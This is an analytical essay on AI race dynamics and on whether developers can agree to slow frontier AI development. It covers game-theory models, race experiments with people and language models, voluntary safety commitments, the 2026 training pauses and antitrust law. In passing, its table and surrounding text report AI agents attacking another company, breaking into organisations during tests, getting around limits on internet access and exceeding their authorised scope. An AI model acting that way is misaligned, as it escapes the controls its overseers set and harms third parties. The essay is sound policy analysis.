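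The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed biases the model in the opposite direction. A developer that slows down can move researchers and chips from capabilities to alignment, which would raise g and reduce what developers give up by pacing. The model therefore probably understates what companies could achieve once they started cooperating.

Perhaps the biggest simplification is that both companies know the hazard. People as well informed as Sacks and Amodei disagree widely about it. Suppose one company believes the hazard is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.15. The more worried company would like to pace, but the other expects to earn more if both race than if both pace, so openness about who has built what won't persuade it to pace. A third party could still help by assessing how dangerous the models are, which is a different job from checking whether anyone has cheated.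 Better evidence could let the companies cooperate if it moved both estimates above the lower cutoff, but it would remove their reason to cooperate if it moved both below.

### Promises with penalties

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume much less of developers than Fudenberg and Koh, whose companies look ahead and calculate. They use *evolutionary game theory*, in which players copy whichever strategies have earned the most, so successful strategies spread. In their model, developers race in pairs to complete a number of steps and win a large prize. Precautions reduce a safe developer's payoff, and it moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at speed s > 1, but it loses everything with probability p.

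If the race is short, the prize matters far more than any income along the way. Unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast but lose it with probability p, so developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But the safe strategy spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 arises because two developers of the same kind split the prize, while an unsafe developer takes all of it against a safe rival. If developers are equally likely to meet either kind, an unsafe developer's average share is therefore three times a safe developer's.

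For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off if all were safe but unsafe development takes over anyway. Copying the rival's last move does not prevent this in a short race. A developer that starts out safe and then copies an unsafe rival is already a step behind, and the prize goes to whoever is ahead. Safe and copying strategies do much better in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize. Recursive self-improvement would make the race short if it gave one company a decisive lead within a year or two.

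Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in the dilemma zone and does harm when p is below the lower threshold, where they say risk-taking raises social welfare. But they measure only the developers' welfare. They show that the results hold when developers share the damage among themselves, which still leaves out everyone else. When the risk falls on the public, their lower zone resembles Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard region, where companies are content to race and others bear most of the danger.

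*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model, in which two developers can promise each other to act safely. The promise counts only if both make it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes the violator by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to promise can race without penalty.

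These promises reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone did. In the lower part of that zone, the most successful strategy was to make the promise, keep it, punish cheats and race against anyone who would not sign. Where the risk was low, most developers refused to sign and raced openly. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then cheated. Punishment by an institution gave similar results to punishment by rivals.

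The commitments in the title are voluntary only in that developers choose whether to sign them. Once two developers have signed, somebody punishes either one if it breaks its word, and the model assumes that every breach is detected. The result therefore supports an arbiter that companies choose to accept, but offers little support for relying on promises alone.

The result also depends on developers competing in pairs. A signer gains nothing by being safe towards a company that has not signed, so it races against that company and is safe with other signers. A real developer cannot do this, because it trains one model to compete with everyone at once, so racing against a single holdout means racing against its fellow signers too. Han and colleagues leave commitments among larger groups to future work, so they do not resolve the problem of outsiders and newcomers.

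### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a simplified AI race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could lose everything, a risk that rose with the share of Unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

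Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people did not. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe, but the rival's last move did. When the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

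The effect in the title is weaker. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often when both had just played Safe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn that neither shows cause and effect. The influence of the rival's last move deserves more confidence because it held up across their analyses and experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma often find the same thing. It fits the concern that suspicion spreads between rivals. But the players were anonymous strangers who played for a few rounds and risked only their own winnings, with no board, reputation or regulator to think about.

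*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 human runs of the same game with 60 runs by each of seven language models. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. When the researchers sorted the runs into eleven patterns of play, people appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three.

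Those figures are weak evidence of how cautious an AI system would be if it had a real say in a company's decisions. When the researchers tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, followed the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed its share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. The comparison is more useful as a warning to researchers who might use language models as cheap substitutes for human players, since they could easily mistake one model's habits for a general law of racing.

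### Simulated races between companies and governments

More detailed simulations include some things the formal models leave out, such as governments, espionage and negotiation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams played the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they divided their research effort and chose policies, some in secret, and a facilitator decided the outcomes.

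Teams agreed to slow down, or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. Governments generally initiated cooperation, by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Teams rarely prioritised rigorous audits, although deception was common. The games that ended well usually involved coordination between states, and often a pause before the most advanced systems existed. No team that was ready to deploy such a system held back because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

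The evidence has serious weaknesses. The three facilitators designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote up their own impressions, and they completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which partly explains why races were frequent.

The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to explain that way. Many worked on AI or were training to work on its governance, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many came from backgrounds familiar with AI safety, so one might expect them to be more cautious than the average executive. But deploying too early in a tabletop game harms no one, and teams have little reason to wait when the session ends the same day.

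## How voluntary commitments have held up

Real developers have sometimes shown more restraint than the players of Intelligence Rising. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training for safety reasons, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release, although no law or agreement required them to. The industry's written promises have a weaker record. Most required little that would slow a company down, nobody had the authority to rule on a breach, and Anthropic withdrew its clearest promise.

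### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Among other things, they agreed to have outsiders help test their models, label AI-generated content, and protect their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. The promises did not include slowing AI development, and the White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

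*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight promises to grade all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A company could have excellent security and still score zero because it had published nothing about it, but rivals could not then find out whether it had kept its promise.

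At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI and the main American developers, went further. Each promised to publish a framework by February 2025 defining what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. Because this was a promise to stop, if only in extreme circumstances, it is the closest precedent for an agreement to pace AI development.

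Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have reached only 52%. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the level of capability at which they would pause development, without which they could hardly break a promise to pause.

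Even a fairly specific accusation went unresolved. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, was more precise. It sorted models into safety levels based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards, and if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, Anthropic promised to pause training or withhold the model until the safeguards were adequate. The company judged its own compliance, but the policy did affect its conduct. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4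 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do together. It replaces fixed conditions for stopping with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors pressed ahead.

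Anthropic had promised to pace its development regardless of what its rivals did. Under competitive pressure, it changed the promise to apply only if it was ahead. This is close to what the argument against voluntary cooperation predicts. Anthropic made the change openly, which is better than secretly breaking the old promise. But if a company can rewrite a pledge by itself, the pledge is evidence of what the company intends now and much weaker evidence of what it will do under pressure.

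The new condition has some logic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company makes nobody safer by slowing down if it is level with a rival that will race regardless. The weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If two careful companies each follow this rule and each believe the other is close behind, neither will pause.

OpenAI had already written a related exception into its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Such a clause lets a careful company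 drop safeguards that no longer make the world safer. But if every company adopts one, the least careful developer can cause all the others to lower their standards.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies' restraint in 2026 came only partly from these policies, and most of it followed an incident or a bad test result. In the table, *reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and an *environment* is the simulated setting where the model attempts them.

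| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Attack on Hugging Face | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Hacking tests with outside partners and the riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the environments |
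| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got around limits on its internet access | No fixed end |
| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

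Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* in August that the company was also shifting resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the dates of its restart, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's own August measures. The information about GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model that OpenAI had begun releasing only that month, comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

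Self-interest can explain most of these decisions. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and a later model had reached the internet without permission. Another escape could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating how several AI companies contained their agents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. A developer in that position has reason to stop even if no one else does. The same is true of a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is high enough.

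The pauses may still have been sincere. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says the September pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the two therefore ask for shared standards, so that a company that takes longer over safety does not lose out to faster competitors.

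But that also means the pauses were separate decisions. No company promised to slow down if another did, so none had an agreement to break. Altman had told his staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Eleven weeks later he was still asking for the standards that would make this possible. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether several companies would keep to an agreement for a year.

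There is little sign that the others slowed in response. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan repost that deserves caution, reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless all asked on the same day for strict limits on AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. But *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' policy statements, found that Meta's official position is that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month.

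Releases are poor evidence of whether Google cut back on training. A model released in October results from training decisions made months earlier, so Google could have released four models while cutting back on the training of a fifth. An outsider would need to see Google's training schedule to find out.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The last pause in the table is the most informative, because Anthropic says that nothing had gone wrong. The company delayed *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment before going on. He calls six weeks very substantial, given that American frontier companies are rarely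 more than a few months apart.

Besides moving a date, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this benefit of slowing down, that staff can move to safety work. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time, and that Amodei will extend the delay if progress on security is not good enough by January.

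*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the company delayed pretraining. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The best evidence of the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, which disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches believes this because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders' confidence in this voluntary delay therefore depends on a law written to protect investors.

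Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing commercial products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the newsletter also describes a longer period of restraint that attracted less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, the company gave up more before it began to campaign for pacing than it has since.

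Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% during trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But they were recovering from a fall the week before, and Tech Trenches notes that a change to a major share index was forcing some funds to buy. The rise therefore cannot show that shareholders welcome restraint. At most, it weakens the prediction that they would immediately revolt against a short delay.

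Amodei announced a second measure the same day. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. He wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives a rough idea of how long he thinks a company can hold back on its own. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which research qualifies.

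Amodei still believes that a good example can change an industry. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators suggests that companies do copy one another. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the leader in such a contest also sets the pace in capabilities, so rivals copy its speed along with its safety practices. He also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised.

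Companies are most likely to copy each other's practices when those practices help them recruit, and less likely to copy long delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. A six-week delay is tiny by comparison, although his estimate depends on a pessimistic view of how soon alignment research will succeed.

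### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two months before Amodei's second essay, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. It sets out four layers of checks, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking.
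2. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it or certifies that companies comply. It also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

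Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the Accord with the agreements its author used to negotiate for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord mostly sets out what the signers "believe" each company "should" do, and no one can prove such a statement false. The article also calls the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the Accord's closing sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to the controls and audits. A signer that never hired an auditor would be breaking that commitment, although no one could enforce it.

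Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, takes a more favourable view, seeing the commitment as a positive step towards an industry standard for self-regulation. National Law Review points out that banks and public companies routinely use outside auditors so that managers are not the only judges of their own controls, and that detailed technical rules might soon be obsolete. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without further tools, such as a duty to fix what the testers find. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that somebody also has to check the auditors, though her own firm sells accredited audits of this kind.

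The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration met the companies and announced some, which CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

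The deadlines make the Accord easier to test, since a company will either have hired an auditor by the new year or not. They also cast some doubt on AI Central's complaint that every signer already had all four layers, because companies that did would be unlikely to need until January to adopt minimum standards. The announcement named no penalty for missing a deadline. The government could still embarrass a company that missed one, or buy less from it, but it has not committed to either.

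A bigger limitation is that none of the four layers addresses how fast companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company could comply with every clause while developing AI as fast as it can, so even perfect compliance would be no evidence that rivals can keep an agreement to limit their pace.

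### The Paris text

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting of governments and technology companies, where seven companies signed a common text. They included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to the news site Libnanews (2026). The developers commit to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

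The directory would improve on the Accord by letting rivals and researchers compare published results, whereas a board committee's reports can stay inside the company. It would also help with the problem Wang and colleagues faced when they graded companies on whatever each had chosen to disclose. But developers would still decide what to test and, unless someone else defines it, what is too sensitive to publish. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or system of sanctions, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Under the text, a developer that published nothing would face no penalty, and one that never signed would have no obligations.

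## Antitrust law and the request that government mediate

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI, and American companies have a legal reason not to sign one that does. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict their output, and a joint slowdown closely resembles such an agreement. If a court treated it as one, the companies could owe damages even if they had all kept their promises and made the public safer.

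### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, under which they examine an agreement's purpose and effects and weigh its benefits to competition against its harm. But they treat a few types, such as price fixing and output restrictions, as illegal *per se*, and condemn those agreements without asking what harm they did or why the companies made them.

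*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes output restrictions as agreements between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product. Agreeing to delay a release limits availability, and agreeing to cap training limits development, so either could be illegal per se. The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight warn that a court would treat companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables far more favorably than companies that agree to slow down collectively.

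The companies could argue for the rule of reason. Courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement outright when they have little experience with its type, or when an industry cannot offer its product at all without some cooperation. Sports leagues are the standard example of the latter, since teams must agree on the rules before they can play a match. The comparison does not help AI companies much, because they already sell models without any such agreement. Novelty is a better argument, because judges have little experience with agreements to stop work after a failed safety test.

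In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend themselves by arguing that competition was dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the feared harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But the precedent is especially unhelpful to AI companies that want to agree to slow down, because the case for pacing is, more or less, that competition is dangerous.

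A company that loses an antitrust suit can owe private plaintiffs three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not object to the agreement. Felstead therefore expects company lawyers to advise against some agreements that would probably survive in court. David Sacks's advice that OpenAI and Anthropic should just slow down is also riskier than it sounds, because section 1 may apply if the companies agree to do so. It does not apply if each company decides alone.

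### A vulnerability report, a common test and a cap on training

The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A developer that discovers how its agents escaped from a test environment might send its rivals a technical description so that they can close the same gap. This resembles sharing information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from antitrust law. The developer would still have to leave out commercial details. Felstead warns that sharing planned release dates or prices could help rivals coordinate, and that even access to an unreleased model might reveal its owner's plans.

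Agreeing on a common test is somewhat riskier. Companies that jointly develop a way to measure whether a model can hack are doing research, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The legal risk grows when a test determines what reaches the market. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set the pass mark gains influence over whether and when a rival can release its model. Companies can reduce this risk if each decides for itself how to respond to a failed test, but then the test doesn't bind any of them.

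A cap on the pace of training is meant to restrict development. Limiting computing power and limiting the use of AI to improve AI would both delay better products, so the choice between them matters little. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, treats discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as legally riskier than exchanges about threats. Each company may set the pace for its own models, but a coordinated slowdown raises greater antitrust concerns.

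Felstead sees little antitrust risk in the version of *Coordinated Pausing* that relies on public pressure alone, but considerable risk in a contract among developers to pause. A version in which each developer signs its own contract with a single auditor is easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Separate contracts don't reliably protect developers either. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

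The features that game theory recommends for a stable agreement therefore increase the companies' risk under antitrust law. An agreement to pace is more likely to last if the companies make detailed commitments, notify one another, let someone verify their conduct and penalise cheats. As Felstead observes, those same features prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding is harder to prove in court but also harder to enforce.

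### Amodei's request and the enforcers' replies

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem, writing in September that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least enable[d]" them, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In his view, officials could stay out of the talks as long as they issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

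A waiver for conversations would let the companies discuss a cap on training, but it would not protect the cap itself. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request, in which AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. Some of the argument in Washington is confusing because people who object to the broad exemption are answering people who defend the narrow waiver.

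Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objects to combining an exemption with regulation. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said on 15 September, according to Mondaq, meaning that the companies would use both to keep competitors out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. This is partly the general charge that rules protect incumbents, but an exemption also creates a risk that rivals could use safety talks to learn one another's commercial plans. A waiver that covered only technical subjects and gave enforcers a record of every meeting would meet much of that objection, though it would also exclude most talk about pace.

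Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could allow coordination on safety, and said that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that nobody had asked for one. Legal uncertainty had evidently not stopped all cooperation, since Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had said two days earlier that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

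The two people who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden also see no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argues that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products, including AI. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's current post, argues that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety.

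When officials from both parties agree on this, a developer can be fairly confident that federal enforcers will not sue it over a vulnerability report. That consensus is much less useful to a company that wants to pace development. Kanter's claim that companies can deliver safety separately holds only if each can take the time, which the developers' employees deny. The argument that joint safety work needs no exemption because it leaves competition intact also does not cover an agreement meant to limit competition for a while.

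### Possible legal shelters

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives companies more room to work together on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests. They have less room to agree to slow down.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that do research together or develop technical standards. Courts must judge such work under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of it can limit damages to the actual loss. A joint project to design safety tests would probably qualify, but an agreement to slow development would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or distributes its products, and most that restrict its other research. Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the companies agree on them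 through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Even then, the companies would have to persuade a court that their pause was reasonable.

A *business review* requires no new law. A company describes what it plans to do, and the Justice Department states how it expects to respond. At best, the department says it does not presently intend to sue. That answer does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. Guidance has the same weakness. According to Mondaq's article, agencies cannot create an exemption that Congress has not enacted, although judges in private lawsuits may find the agencies' views persuasive.

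Developers also have little official guidance. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines for collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines would have been little help to frontier developers anyway. They generally presumed a collaboration lawful if the partners had no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. A pact that included every leading developer would fail both tests.

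The strongest existing protection from antitrust liability may be section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, the government can bring companies together to draw up a *voluntary agreement*. Companies that act within an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including claims by states and private plaintiffs. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

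The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to the people who needed them, and using the power to slow an industry down would be new. There is a case for it, though, because the Act counts the protection of critical infrastructure as national defence, and a swarm of AI agents that took over the internet would threaten that infrastructure. The larger obstacle is political, because the president would have to find that the danger justified an agreement, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

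Congress could also write a new exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on the cybersecurity law, which would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a danger from frontier models. Federal enforcers could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Unlike guidance, the act would protect companies from private lawsuits over sharing a vulnerability report. But a cap on training is not information, and it is doubtful that it counts as assistance, so an exemption for caps would have to name them. It would also need to settle who decides when a cap begins and ends, since companies that controlled both could keep a profitable cap in place after the danger had passed.

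### What a government mediator would change

A mediator carries information between the parties and proposes terms, but cannot impose them. If the government took this role, the practical risk of a lawsuit would fall. Companies could tell an official about their unreleased models instead of telling each other, which would avoid the exchanges that carry the most legal risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowledge of hidden progress also allows pacing to survive. The Justice Department would also be unlikely to challenge an agreement that the government had brokered.

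An agreement mediated by government would still be an agreement between competitors. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the programme and tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. Informal support from officials is therefore no substitute for an approved agreement under the Defense Production Act or a new exemption. States, consumers and the next administration could all sue over a mediated pact. An American mediator also could not protect the companies from competition authorities abroad.

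Felstead writes that a statute requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a statute soon. But under current law, a regulator can slow frontier development more easily than an arbiter chosen by the companies can, regardless of which would judge the dangers better.

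### The subscribers' lawsuit

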